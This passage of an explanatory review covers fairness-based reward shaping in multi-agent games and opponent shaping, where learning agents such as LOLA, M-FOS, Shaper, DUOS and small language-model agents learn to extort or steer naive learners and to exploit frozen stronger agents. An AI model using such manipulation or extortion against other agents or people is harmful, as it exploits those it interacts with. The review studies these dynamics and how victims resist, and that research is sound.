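Mixed populations with a high average target avoided this problem. Within them, agents with higher targets cleaned more and were more likely to leave the last apple in a patch. They also earned less relative to their partners than agents with lower targets did, so more of the burden of cooperation fell on the more altruistic agents. It is less clear that the variety in targets itself helped. McKee and colleagues did not train a population in which every agent had a target of 75°, so the last row of the table differs from the uniform populations in both average target and variety. At an average of 45°, where a direct comparison is possible, the mixed populations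 did only slightly better, and their results varied widely between runs.

### When earnings differ for other reasons

Both methods treat a gap in earnings as evidence that the agents behaved differently. This is reasonable when the agents are identical, because one that earns much more than its neighbours has probably taken more than its share. Demir and colleagues tested what happens when the gap has another cause.

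The experiments use two versions each of Coins and Harvest, one with unequal payoffs and one with unequal power to act. In the first version of Coins, one player earns 1.5 points per coin and the other 0.5, with the penalties for theft scaled to match. In the second, whenever one particular player steals a coin, only coins of that player's colour appear for a while. The first version of Harvest has ten agents, of which five earn 1.5 points per apple and five earn 0.5. In the second, all ten earn the same, but five have a wider beam. The beam removes its target, as in the original Harvest. All the agents have the same network and are naive learners, each with its own copy of the Q-learning rule.

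In Harvest, Demir and colleagues measured conflict by "peace", the number of agents minus the average number out of the game at any time. They calculated it separately for each type of agent. The table summarises the results before any repair.

| Inequality | Own reward only | With inequity aversion | With a 45° target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coins: coin rewards | Both take any coin and earn about zero | Some cooperation, with most difficulty for the high-reward agent | Little improvement |
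| Coins: effect of theft | Both steal, and the agent with the extra power earns less | More cooperation | Less cooperation than with the repaired method |
| Harvest: apple rewards | The orchard collapses, and low-reward agents fire more | Low-reward agents stop moving | High-reward agents are out of the game more often |
| Harvest: beam width | Much conflict, with wide-beam agents hitting more | Better for the group, but a wider gap between types | A gap between types remains |

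Demir and colleagues also tested social value orientation in the ordinary version of Coins, where the players are equal. Even with the best settings they found, it did worse than inequity aversion, so inequality between the players was not the only reason for the 45° target's weak results in Coins.

In Coins with unequal rewards, inequity aversion gives the low-reward player an incentive to take the other player's coins. When the low-reward player takes a coin of its own colour, it gains 0.5 and the gap narrows by 0.5. When it takes a coin of the other player's colour, it also gains 0.5, but the other player loses 3, so the gap narrows by 3.5. As long as the low-reward player is well behind, taking the other player's coin reduces its penalty for being behind seven times as much as taking its own.

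### Why the low-reward agents stopped moving

In Harvest with unequal apple rewards, the low-reward agents trained with inequity aversion stopped moving, and the high-reward agents collected the remaining apples. Demir and colleagues attribute this to the heavy penalty that low-reward agents received for falling behind. With their settings of γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.9, a reward of 1 point adds about 9.2 to the smoothed reward when summed over all later steps. The envy weight α was 3. If all ten agents pick apples at the same rate, five of them earn three times as much as each low-reward agent. By the formula, each low-reward agent then loses about 30 points to envy for every point it earns from apples.

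The size of the penalty does not fully explain why the agents stopped, because standing still widens the gap. While a low-reward agent is behind the five high-reward agents, picking one more apple would give it 0.5 points directly and reduce its envy penalty by about 7.6 points. That reduction is a stronger incentive to pick apples than the direct reward.

A more likely explanation is that the agents could not learn which of their actions helped, though Demir and colleagues did not test this. When a high-reward agent picks an apple, each low-reward agent behind it loses about 4.6 points, whatever it was doing at the time. Five neighbours cause such losses continually, which can hide the effect of the agent's own choices. Wei and colleagues report a related problem with their method, in which agents also learn from others' rewards. When those rewards have little connection to what an agent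 did, they act as noise and slow its learning.

### Why they fired at the high-reward agents

With social value orientation, the low-reward agents kept moving. This may be because an agent's distance from its target angle is limited, while the envy penalty has no upper limit. With a 45° target and no negative rewards, an agent can never be more than 45° from its target, however much the others earn.

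The high-reward agents spent more time out of the game than the low-reward agents, although both types fired successfully about equally often. Demir and colleagues conclude that the low-reward agents were targeting the high-reward ones. This is an interpretation, because the measures do not record who hit whom, but the formula supports it.

Suppose again that all ten agents pick apples at the same rate. A low-reward agent earns 0.5 for every 1.06 that the others earn on average, which gives it a reward angle of about 65°, well above its target of 45°. It can lower the angle by earning more or by making the others earn less. Stopping one high-reward agent from earning anything lowers the angle by about 4°, compared with only about 1° for stopping another low-reward agent. The agent therefore lowers its angle most by stopping whichever neighbour earns the most, even if that neighbour has never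 overpicked or fired at anyone.

A high-reward agent has the opposite incentive. Its angle is about 32°, so it would come closer to its target if the others earned more. The penalty discourages it from attacking the others but encourages them to attack it. In an ordinary game, such attacks would look like justified punishment, because the richest agent is often the greediest.

### Three repairs

Demir and colleagues propose three changes, and call the resulting methods Fair&Local. The first is to rescale each agent's smoothed reward to its own range before comparing it with anyone else's:

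ê_i = (e_i − lowest e_i so far) / (highest e_i so far − lowest e_i so far).

The result lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well an agent is doing by its own standards. Only the comparison uses this rescaled value, and the agent still receives its ordinary reward for each coin or apple.

Demir and colleagues use a prisoner's dilemma from a 1973 study by John Sheposh and Philip Gallo, in which both players face the same choices but the second player's payoffs are three times as large. If both cooperate, the first player earns 4 and the second earns 12. The first player's payoffs range from −3 to 5 and the second's from −9 to 15. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the payoffs for cooperating are (4 + 3)/8 and (12 + 9)/24, which both equal 0.875.

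| Outcome | Low earner | High earner | Low earner, rescaled | High earner, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 4 | 12 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| Only the low earner defects | 5 | −9 | 1 | 0 |
| Only the high earner defects | −3 | 15 | 0 | 1 |
| Both defect | −2 | −6 | 0.125 | 0.125 |

This example applies inequity aversion to a single round, using the weights from Hughes and colleagues (α = 5, β = 0.05) without rescaling. When both agents cooperate, the low earner is 8 points behind, so its modified reward is 4 − 5 × 8 = −36. If it defects against a cooperator, it is 14 points ahead and gets 5 − 0.05 × 14 = 4.3. Inequity aversion therefore raises its gain from defecting from 1 point to about 40. Although the penalty is meant to support cooperation, the low earner would even prefer mutual defection, which gives it −2.2, to mutual cooperation.

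With rescaling, there is no gap when both agents cooperate, so the low earner keeps its 4 points. If it defects alone, the gap is 1 and it gets 5 − 0.05 = 4.95. In this example, rescaling removes the false grievance, but the guilt penalty is only 0.05, so the low earner still gains 0.95 by defecting. The guilt weight would have to be larger for cooperation to give it the higher reward.

The second repair multiplies each agent's social penalties by an agent-specific weight, φ. Demir and colleagues argue that agents with more influence over the environment should meet a stricter standard, much as progressive taxation taxes higher incomes at higher rates.

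The third change makes the comparison local. In the original methods, every agent sees everyone's smoothed reward at every step. In the repaired methods, an agent sees the rescaled rewards only of agents within its view. For any agent out of view, it copies the most recent estimate held by one of the agents it can see, so reward information spreads between neighbours with a delay. This change matters only in Harvest, because each player in Coins sees the whole board.

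The repaired methods did better in all four games. In Coins with unequal rewards, repaired inequity aversion led both players to collect only their own coins. In Harvest with unequal apple rewards, the low-reward agents became active again and fired less, and repaired social value orientation closed the gap in peace between low- and high-reward agents. In Harvest with unequal beams, the two types of agents also became more alike in behavior and earnings.

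Demir and colleagues tested the three changes only together, so the results do not show how much each one contributed. The weights also complicate the comparison because they were above 1 for nearly every type. The repaired methods therefore changed the overall strength of the penalties as well as how agents compare themselves.

### Whether rescaled fairness is fair

Rescaling leaves the weaker agent with less. In the example, the agents still earn 4 and 12, and neither is penalized. This is acceptable by the standard of the cooperation floor, because each agent gets exactly what it would earn from mutual cooperation. But if the points are something both could use equally well, such as food or money, the split may still be unfair, and the rescaled reward gives the richer agent no reason to share.

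Other methods aim for equal returns. Kim and Sycara (2025), in *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, trained agents in a version of Coins where one colour appears more often, and in versions of Cleanup and Harvest where some agents start closer to the waste or the apples. Their algorithm changes the learning step and leaves the reward as it is. It computes two directions for updating an agent's policy, one that raises the agent's own return and one that raises the group's average. If the two conflict, it follows the direction for whichever return is lower, after removing the part that would reduce the other. They prove that all agents' returns converge to the same value under certain assumptions, including that such conflicts keep recurring. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) also builds fairness into the training objective,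 and reports less inequality in Cleanup and Harvest while total reward stayed high.

Neither standard suits every case. Equal earnings make little sense if the two agents' points are in different units, as the tripled payoffs above might be. Requiring equal positions within each agent's own range avoids that problem, but it makes little sense if a stronger agent is keeping the other's range small.

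This second case points to a weakness in the rescaling formula, although Demir and colleagues report no experiment on it. The range comes from the rewards an agent has already received, not from what it could earn. Suppose a weak agent could reach a smoothed reward of 10 with a considerate partner, but its partner has always taken nearly everything and it has never done better than 1. When it reaches 0.9, its rescaled value is 0.9. A partner with a smoothed reward of 9 in a range from 0 to 10 has the same value, so the formula finds no inequality. It cannot distinguish an agent that has always been poor from one that is doing well on a small scale. A reward based on what the partner is able to do would avoid this particular problem.

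Past losses can also make an agent look better off. Suppose two agents' smoothed rewards both peaked at 1 and are now 0. One agent has never been below 0, so its rescaled value is 0. The other once fell to −2 because a partner stole its coins, so its rescaled value is (0 + 2)/3, or about 0.67. The victim of the theft therefore counts as better off, and guilt would penalise it for being ahead. Random exploration early in training may give even a weak agent some high rewards and so widen its range. Demir and colleagues found that the ranges settled quickly, but this does not show that they reflected what each agent could have earned.

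### Who should carry the heavier weight

The agent weights raise a separate problem because φ multiplies both α and β, which increases an agent's envy along with its guilt. In Harvest, Demir and colleagues used α = 3 and β = 0.05, with φ = 4 for agents with an ordinary beam and φ = 6 for those with a wide one. This gave the wide-beam agents an envy weight of 18 instead of 12, and a guilt weight of 0.3 instead of 0.2. If a wide-beam agent falls behind, it has a stronger incentive than the ordinary-beam agents to use its beam. A weight on guilt alone would match the stated aim more closely. This objection follows from the formula, but in the experiment the repaired methods reduced conflict.

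The weights were also set by hand, and in Coins they do not follow the principle behind them.

| Game and type of agent | φ with inequity aversion | φ with social value orientation |
|---|---|---|
| Coins: low-reward | 4 | 2 |
| Coins: high-reward | 12 | 6 |
| Coins: ordinary player | 13.5 | 4.5 |
| Coins: player with the extra power | 8 | 1.5 |
| Harvest: low-reward or ordinary beam | 4 | 1 |
| Harvest: high-reward or wide beam | 6 | 1.5 |

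In Coins with unequal rewards, the low-reward player has the smaller weight even though it can do more damage by stealing. In the other version of Coins, the player whose thefts change which coins appear has a smaller weight than the ordinary player. Only the Harvest weights clearly put a heavier burden on the agents with more power or higher rewards.

The rescaling may explain part of this. It makes the largest possible gap 1 for every agent, but the agents' actual rewards still differ in size. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the low earner gains 1 point by defecting on a cooperator and the high earner gains 3, so the high earner needs a guilt weight three times as large to cancel the gain. In Coins, the high-reward player earns three times as much per coin as the low-reward player, and its weight is also three times as large under both methods. The larger weight may therefore just correct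 for its larger rewards.

Measuring the weights would be better than choosing them, but it is hard. Mehta and Shah (2026), in *Calibrating Artificial Guilt*, estimated a guilt weight from the happiness ratings of 40 people who had chosen between safe payments and lotteries, sometimes for a partner as well as themselves. The estimate was 1.118, with a standard error of 7.39, so the data hardly constrain it. The human participants chose the safe option 48% of the time. Agents trained with the estimated weight chose it 46% of the time, and agents trained with a weight of 1 chose it 40% of the time. Mehta and Shah trained each version only once, so chance could explain the closer match.

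### Differences in learning ability

Demir and colleagues leave differences in learning ability to future work. Their agents had unequal payoffs or unequal powers, but all learned in the same way. Rescaling is harder when an agent earns less because it learns slowly, since its best result so far is a poor guide to what it will eventually be able to do.

The formula would also give odd results as such an agent improved. Whenever the agent set a new personal record, its rescaled value would be exactly 1, the highest possible, even if it still earned far less than its partner. A skilled partner earning slightly less than its own record would then count as worse off. The slow learner would receive a guilt penalty for being ahead, and the skilled partner would receive an envy penalty.

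## Agents that steer how another agent learns

When an agent learns from its rewards, a partner that affects those rewards can change its behaviour. Opponent shaping means choosing actions for their effect on how another agent learns. It is the clearest case of unequal learning ability, because two agents can have the same moves and payoffs and differ only in whether they take the other's learning into account. All the agents in the experiments below learned by playing the game, except for human players and a few fixed programs.

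### LOLA's extra term

A naive learner updates its policy as if the other agent's would stay the same. LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness) looks one step further. Foerster and colleagues have agent 1 assume that agent 2 is about to make a naive update of size η,

Δθ₂ = η · ∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂),

where ∇₁ and ∇₂ stand for gradients over the first and second agent's parameters. Agent 1 then tries to raise V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂), its reward after that update, instead of V₁(θ₁, θ₂). For small steps, this leads to the learning rule

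θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ · ∇₁V₁ + δη · (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂.

The first added term is the naive update. In the second, ∇₂V₁ measures how much agent 1 would gain from each possible change in agent 2's policy, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how much agent 1 can alter agent 2's next update by changing its own policy.

A simplified prisoner's dilemma makes the effect easier to see. With payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3, cooperating in a round always costs a player 1 point and gives the other player 2. A player's average score is therefore −2, minus its own rate of cooperation, plus twice the other's rate. Suppose agent 2 cooperates in a share c of rounds. Agent 1 answers cooperation by cooperating in the next round with probability r, and always answers defection with defection. Over a long game, agent 1 cooperates in a share rc of rounds, so

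V₁ = −2 + (2 − r)c and V₂ = −2 + (2r − 1)c.

If both agents are naive learners, agent 1's gradient over r is −c, so it returns less and less cooperation. Agent 2's gradient over c is 2r − 1, so it starts to cooperate less once r drops below ½, and both end up defecting. LOLA adds 2η(2 − r) to agent 1's gradient, which favors a higher r. With η = 0.5, this term is large enough to raise r to 1 against a fully cooperative partner, so agent 1 plays tit-for-tat. With η = 0.1 and r at ½, the term outweighs the naive gradient only while agent 2 cooperates in less than 30% of rounds, because it includes the benefit of only one small learning step by agent 2.

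In the full game, pairs of LOLA agents did learn to play roughly tit-for-tat. But each agent wrongly treats the other as a naive learner. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant", because a LOLA agent expects to shape its opponent without adapting to the opponent's shaping. This mistake can lead to large losses. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) tested LOLA in a version of Chicken where both players lose 100 points if neither swerves. Two LOLA agents averaged −85.96, because each kept going straight to make the other swerve.

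LOLA's second-order derivatives also take a lot of computation. *Opponent shaping as a model for manipulation and cooperation* explains that a later method, Advantage Alignment, avoids this. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) generalises LOLA to any internal state that the other agent updates in a known way. LOLA is the special case in which that state is the opponent's parameters, whereas the new method shapes the opponent's beliefs.

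### The arithmetic of extortion

An agent that plans further ahead than LOLA has a more profitable option than tit-for-tat. In 2012 William Press and Freeman Dyson proved a surprising fact about the infinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, which *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance* restates: a player that remembers only the last round can impose a linear relation between the two players' scores, whatever the other player does. Strategies that do this are known as zero-determinant strategies. The extortionate ones impose

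own score + 2 = χ · (other's score + 2), with χ greater than 1.

Since −2 is the payoff for mutual defection, the extortioner's gain over mutual defection is χ times its partner's.

Agent 1's strategy in the simplified game has this property. Its gain over −2 is (2 − r)c and its partner's is (2r − 1)c, so the ratio between them is χ = (2 − r)/(2r − 1), however often the partner cooperates. Tit-for-tat has r = 1, so χ = 1 and the gains are equal. An extortioner with χ = 3 has r = 5/7, so it defects 2/7 of the time against a partner that always cooperates. It gets −1 in 5/7 of the rounds and 0 in the others, averaging about −0.71. The partner gets −1 in 5/7 of the rounds and −3 in the others, averaging about −1.57. As r falls towards ½, χ grows without limit, and the extortioner's average approaches −0.5 while the partner's approaches −2.

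The partner's best reply is still to cooperate every time, because its score rises with c as long as r is above ½. If it always defects, it gets −2 instead of −1.57. A naive learner facing this strategy will therefore learn to cooperate every time, and the extortioner will gain three times as much as the learner from each improvement.

However, extortion works only against a partner that gives in. Two extortioners soon end up defecting against each other, because each always defects after the other defects and sometimes defects even after the other cooperates.

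### A game in which every step is an episode

M-FOS (Model-Free Opponent Shaping) learned to extort without being instructed to. Lu and colleagues trained it in a meta-game in which each step is a whole episode of the prisoner's dilemma. At each step, M-FOS receives the policies that both players used in the last episode and chooses its policy for the next one. Its reward is its score in that next episode. Between episodes, the other agent updates its policy by its own learning rule. After 100 episodes, both players start again from random policies, and over many such runs M-FOS learns to choose the policies that give it the highest total score.

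M-FOS treats the partner's learning as an ordinary part of the environment, one that responds to what M-FOS does. It can therefore be trained with standard methods, without access to the partner's learning rule or rewards. M-FOS won because it accounts for all 100 learning steps, while LOLA accounts for only one, even though LOLA had a perfect model of the naive learner in the same tournament.

| Match | First player's score | Second player's score |
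|---|---|---|
| Extortioner with χ = 3 against a full cooperator (calculated) | −0.71 | −1.57 |
| Limit of extortion as χ grows (calculated) | −0.50 | −2.00 |
| LOLA against naive learner | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| M-FOS against naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| M-FOS against LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| M-FOS against M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |

Against both weaker learners, M-FOS scored above −1, the payoff for mutual cooperation, while the weaker learners scored below −2, the payoff for mutual defection. This counts as exploitation whether the baseline is mutual cooperation or mutual defection, unlike the match between LOLA and a naive learner.

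The naive learner got less than −2, although it could have had at least −2 by always defecting. No fixed extortion strategy can push a partner below that level if the partner finds its best reply, but M-FOS changes its strategy. Lu and colleagues' plots of one run show it playing tit-for-tat until the naive learner is cooperative enough, then switching back and forth between an extortion-like policy and defection. The naive learner updates only once after each episode, so it is always adapting to a policy that M-FOS has just dropped.

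The simplified game gives almost the same numbers. The partner starts by always cooperating (c = 1), and each update changes c by 0.1 times its gradient. Agent 1 defects for a whole episode, so it gets 0 and the partner gets −3. The partner's gradient is −1, so c falls only to 0.9. In the next episode agent 1 plays tit-for-tat, both get −1.1, and c returns to 1. If agent 1 keeps alternating, it averages −0.55 and its partner averages −2.05. In the actual match, the scores imply that the naive learner cooperated in about 95% of rounds and M-FOS in about 40%.

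A quicker learner would avoid this loss but could still be extorted. Lu and colleagues also trained M-FOS against an agent that sees M-FOS's next policy in advance and computes a best reply to it with a thousand gradient steps. A best reply never earns less than −2. M-FOS nevertheless averaged −0.71, exactly what an extortioner with χ = 3 gets from a full cooperator, and its policy imposed a nearly linear relation between the two agents' scores. The victim had more information about the next episode than M-FOS did and used a lot of computation, but its best reply was still to give in.

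These results depend partly on how M-FOS was trained. Lu and colleagues used two optimisation methods and reported the better result for each opponent. With the other method, the naive learner got −1.69, which is above mutual defection, and the match with LOLA ended close to mutual cooperation (−1.03 and −1.02). Foerster and colleagues had found that an agent gained nothing extra by anticipating LOLA's own update, and took this as a sign that LOLA was hard to exploit. M-FOS's better result against LOLA suggests that LOLA is hard to exploit only for opponents that look a short way ahead.

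M-FOS lost to LOLA in Chicken, scoring −0.94 to LOLA's 0.87, because after its first update LOLA committed to going straight. M-FOS came out ahead, with 0.5 to −1.5, only when it could also learn which policy to start with.

The score of −1.01 between two M-FOS agents depended on the order of training. Lu and colleagues first trained each agent against only naive learners, then gradually replaced these with other M-FOS agents. By the end, the agents played something close to tit-for-tat. Training that begins with two shapers is unstable, and its outcome depends heavily on how they are initialized.

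### Larger games

Lu and colleagues repeated the test in Coins, on a 3×3 grid, where M-FOS could no longer see its partner's policy and had to infer it from past play. When the two were paired, M-FOS scored 44.26 and the naive learner −24.62. Two M-FOS agents scored 20.56 each, and two naive learners 4.25 each. The naive learner therefore scored about 45 points less than each agent in the M-FOS pair and about 29 points less than it would have with another naive learner. It also learned during the run to take more coins of its own colour, which made it a more useful partner for M-FOS.

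Some of this advantage may come from practice rather than shaping. Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, point out that a trained shaper has played Coins many times, while each new partner starts untrained. The shaper can take every coin before the novice reaches one, which leaves the novice unable to learn. The researchers changed what the agents see so that novices could learn, then measured the effect of practice by pairing novices with an experienced naive agent. The experienced agent earned 0.70 an episode and the novice −0.3. A trained shaper earned 4.63 and its partner −3.35, so practice explains only a small part of the gap in this version.

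Khan and colleagues' own method, Shaper, replaces the two networks of M-FOS with a single recurrent network whose memory carries over between steps and between episodes. Shaper can therefore track both what its partner just did and how the partner is changing. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma with a limited number of rounds, Shaper scored −0.1 and the naive learner scored −2.8, which is close to what a player gets for cooperating while the other defects. In one test, the partner stopped learning after two episodes. Shaper switched to exploiting the partner's final policy and outscored a version without memory across episodes (−0.8 against −1.25).

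The same method had a very different effect in a larger environment, a gridworld version of the prisoner's dilemma. Players collect "cooperate" and "defect" coins, and the mix a player holds determines how likely it is to cooperate when it meets another player.

| Pair | First agent | Naive partner |
|---|---|---|
| Two naive learners | 5.56 | 5.56 |
| M-FOS and naive learner | 15.49 | 23.88 |
| Shaper and naive learner | 22.44 | 21.49 |

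Here the weaker agent earned about four times as much with a shaper as with an equal. Early on, Shaper picked up nearly all the coins, especially the defect coins, so mostly cooperate coins were left for its partner. The partner then earned some reward when it met Shaper with mostly cooperate coins, and learned to collect that mix. This increased Shaper's own reward, because neither agent could score until both had picked up a coin, so Shaper needed a partner that was competent and willing to interact. Another shaper, M-FOS, earned less than the learner it was shaping.

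### How shapers come to cooperate with each other

Two shapers do not always cooperate when they meet, and *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation of when they do. Its learning-aware agents observe several episodes in a row and train on the total reward, while naive agents see only the current episode. In the prisoner's dilemma, learning-aware agents first learned to extort naive ones. When two of these extortionate agents then trained against each other, both became cooperative. An extortionate policy still rewards its partner for cooperating more, so each agent pushed the other towards cooperation by trying to extort it.

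Groups of only learning-aware agents got stuck in mutual defection. None of them could watch a partner learn within a few episodes, so they couldn't discover that their behaviour could make others more cooperative. Groups that also contained naive agents escaped mutual defection, because the learning-aware agents learned to move away from pure defection by playing naive agents, and from extortion to cooperation by playing one another. This also explains the training order that worked for M-FOS.

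Meulemans and colleagues apply the same explanation to LOLA. A LOLA agent simulates a naive learner that starts from the other LOLA agent's actual policy. If the agent looks only a few steps ahead, the simulated learner stays close to that policy, so the agent is in effect training against both a naive learner and another shaper. If it looks many steps ahead, the simulated learner moves far from that policy, and the agent is in effect training against only a naive learner. Pairs of LOLA agents that looked far ahead did badly because each tried to extort the other. When a new naive learner was trained against one of these agents, it gave in to extortion.

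So the naive agents help produce cooperation but do not necessarily share in it. In Meulemans and colleagues' larger experiments, learning-aware agents cooperated with one another but continued to exploit naive ones. In a two-player version of Cleanup, they got their naive partners to do more of the cleaning. These partners still earned more than they did with agents trained by other shaping methods, partly because the players fired at each other less and the river was cleaner.

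*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) shows that agents can come to cooperate without being divided into naive and learning-aware ones. Each agent played 100-round games, half against other learning agents and half against random fixed strategies, without being told which kind of partner it faced. To do well, it had to work out its partner's strategy during the game and adapt. The agents ended up cooperating with one another, but they defected if they knew from the start whom they faced or met only other learning agents.

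To find out why, Weis and colleagues froze an agent that had learned to adapt within a game and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it. When two extortioners trained this way were then trained against each other, they became cooperative. The frozen agent could be extorted because it was so responsive, not because it played badly. It quickly found the best reply to a wide range of strategies, while its partner changed only slowly, over many games.

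### Language models and discovered learning rules

Language models can also shape each other when they train on a game. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) used two copies of a small model, Gemma 2 2B. The naive copy updated after each episode of 20 rounds, while the shaper updated only after five episodes. The shaper's prompt also included a running count of how often each outcome had occurred. A control experiment showed that giving a model more information of this kind does not by itself make it a shaper. The table gives average points per round.

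| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Naive partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each on average | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| Prisoner's dilemma with the shaper's payoff changed | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the naive copy scored a tenth of what players get from mutual defection. In Chicken, each pair of naive learners settled on one player swerving and the other going straight, with the roles decided by chance. The shaper always ended up as the one going straight. In Stag Hunt, where nobody gains by defecting on a cooperator, shaping tripled both players' scores.

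The last row of the table is the most relevant to training. Garcia Segura and colleagues changed only the shaper's reward, making mutual cooperation its best outcome. The shaper then taught a selfish partner to cooperate. Rewarding the shaper with the sum of both players' points worked less well, even though it seems kinder. The equilibrium moved to one where the shaper cooperates and its partner defects. They tested only one small model, with one-word moves and no conversation, so it is unclear how larger models that can talk to each other would behave.

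DUOS, a successor to M-FOS, needs less information about its partner. In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a network to find this learning rule, which uses only the agent's own payoffs and what happened in its own matches. At the end of 50 matches of the prisoner's dilemma, a naive learner was cooperating in 92.9% of rounds and DUOS in 16.4%. When Lee and colleagues replayed the matches with DUOS using its final policy from the first match onwards, the naive learner cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds, so its earlier cooperation depended on how DUOS's policy changed over time. Two copies of DUOS reached 99.8% mutual cooperation.

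The same rule therefore cooperates with an equal and exploits a weaker learner, without needing a label to tell them apart. If DUOS had been tested only against copies of itself, it would have looked like a nearly perfect cooperator. But in Coins, DUOS learned a rule almost identical to ordinary reinforcement learning and did no shaping. In Chicken against Shaper or M-FOS, neither agent would yield, and they mostly crashed.

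### What a victim needs in order to resist

People are harder to extort than naive learners. In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014), 60 students each played 60 rounds against a fixed computer program, without knowing what they were playing against. Some programs were extortionate, and the stronger of these used χ = 3. Others were generous, meaning they encouraged cooperation but never earned more than their partner. In theory, students would have earned the most against any of the programs by always cooperating.

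The extortionate programs earned more than the students they played. But the students cooperated with them in only 34.2% of rounds, compared with 67.7% for the generous programs, and the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones. Refusing to cooperate punished the extortionate programs. When a student cooperated 10% less with the stronger extortioner, the student lost 1.1 cents a round and the program lost 2.9 cents, about 2.6 times as much. This is close to the theory's prediction of 3 times as much, which follows because an extortioner's share of the gains is also its share of the losses when the gains disappear.

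*Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* reports that this resistance has limits. In its experiment, people played for longer and knew that their partner was a computer. Once they had had time to learn, they cooperated about equally with extortionate and generous programs, and the extortionate programs earned more. More than half of the extortionate programs eventually averaged more than they would have earned from mutual cooperation. Perhaps people resist mainly when they think someone is treating them unfairly, and otherwise learn to give in much as a naive learner does.

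A victim therefore has to notice the extortion before it can resist. It can do this only by comparing how much each side has cooperated over many rounds. Single moves don't identify an extortioner, because many other players also cooperate often and sometimes defect. A naive learner may have the necessary information in its record of past play, but it uses that record only to improve its own score.

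The victim also needs a reason to accept a lower score for a while. Dislike of inequality could be one, and more than half of Hilbe and colleagues' participants said that equality had influenced their decisions. The envy penalty from inequity aversion could give an artificial agent the same reason. A player who gives in to an extortioner with χ = 3 gains 0.43 points a round but falls 0.86 behind, so any envy weight α above 0.5 makes refusing better. This is only a calculation, and such an agent might also refuse partners who earn more for innocent reasons, as the low-reward agents in Harvest did.

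A victim can also refuse because it expects the extortioner to adapt, accepting a lower payoff now in the hope of a higher one later. This is roughly what happens when two shapers meet. Training against exploiters may also help. Lee and colleagues repeatedly trained new opponents to beat DUOS and added them to its training partners, which cut its exploitability in matching pennies, a zero-sum game, from 0.376 to 0.144.

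Refusal changes an extortioner's behaviour only if the extortioner can learn and has something to lose by carrying on. The programs in the 2014 experiment were fixed, so the students' refusals could lower the programs' earnings but not change their behaviour. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, human players who could win a €10 bonus kept extorting even though their partners punished them, and the bonus more than made up for their losses. D’Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people often tried to extort each other, but succeeded only in games where extortion was part of a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player could gain by changing strategy alone. In the other games, cooperation broke down. *Outlearning extortioners* proposes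 "unbending" strategies, in which a player refuses to give in until an extortioner that is still learning finds fairness more profitable.

Finally, the extortioner must not be able to replace its victim easily. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski, 2016), one student in each group played the prisoner's dilemma with two others at once. In some groups, this student could also swap one partner for a waiting player every ten rounds. Of the 29 students who had this option, 13 became extortioners, compared with 1 of the 17 who did not have it. These 13 earned 27.1 cents per interaction and their partners earned 16.1, while students who could swap partners but chose not to extort earned 22.1, as did their partners. The few who resisted an extortioner usually lost their place, and many of the replaced players said afterwards that they regretted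 their early choices.

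## When the less capable agent exploits the more capable one

Shapers such as M-FOS exploit weaker learners by accounting for how those learners change. A weak agent that is still learning can also exploit a much stronger one that has stopped learning. This has happened with language models in a bargaining game and with Go programs. In Go, the winning attacker was too weak to beat human amateurs.

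### Trust and Split

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, designed a bargaining game called Trust and Split. Two players divide ten coins in each of ten rounds. Each privately receives a hand from rock-paper-scissors. The player with the winning hand values each coin at 10 points, and the other values it at 1. The players take turns to send one message each, then each states how many coins it wants. Both hands and both requests become visible before the next round. If the players ask for p₁ and p₂ coins, player 1 gets

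10 · p₁ / max(10, p₁ + p₂).

Players therefore get what they ask for if the requests add up to ten or less. If both ask for ten, each gets five.

The pair earns the most, 100 points, if the player with the winning hand takes everything, and only 55 if they split evenly. Cooperating means asking for nothing with the losing hand, hoping the partner will do the same when the hands are reversed. Cooperation also depends on honest messages, because neither player can see the other's hand.

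The table gives a player's average score per round, calculated from these rules. It assumes that both players tell the truth about their hands and win equally often, and that a defector always asks for ten coins.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 50 | 25 |
| Player defects | 52.5 | 27.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma with a weak temptation to defect. Whatever the partner does, a player who defects gains 2.5 points and the partner loses 25. Lying makes the imbalance worse. If a defector with the losing hand convinces a cooperator that it has the winning one, it gets all ten coins instead of five, which gives it 5 extra points while the cooperator loses 50.

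### A small model against a larger one

Piche and colleagues first trained several open language models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Each model played against itself in Trust and Split, in a similar game without messages, and in a prisoner's dilemma with the moves renamed A and B. Training raised the probability of what a player had written in games where it received a higher reward than in other games with the same random seed. It used only the player's own reward, so the models were naive learners.

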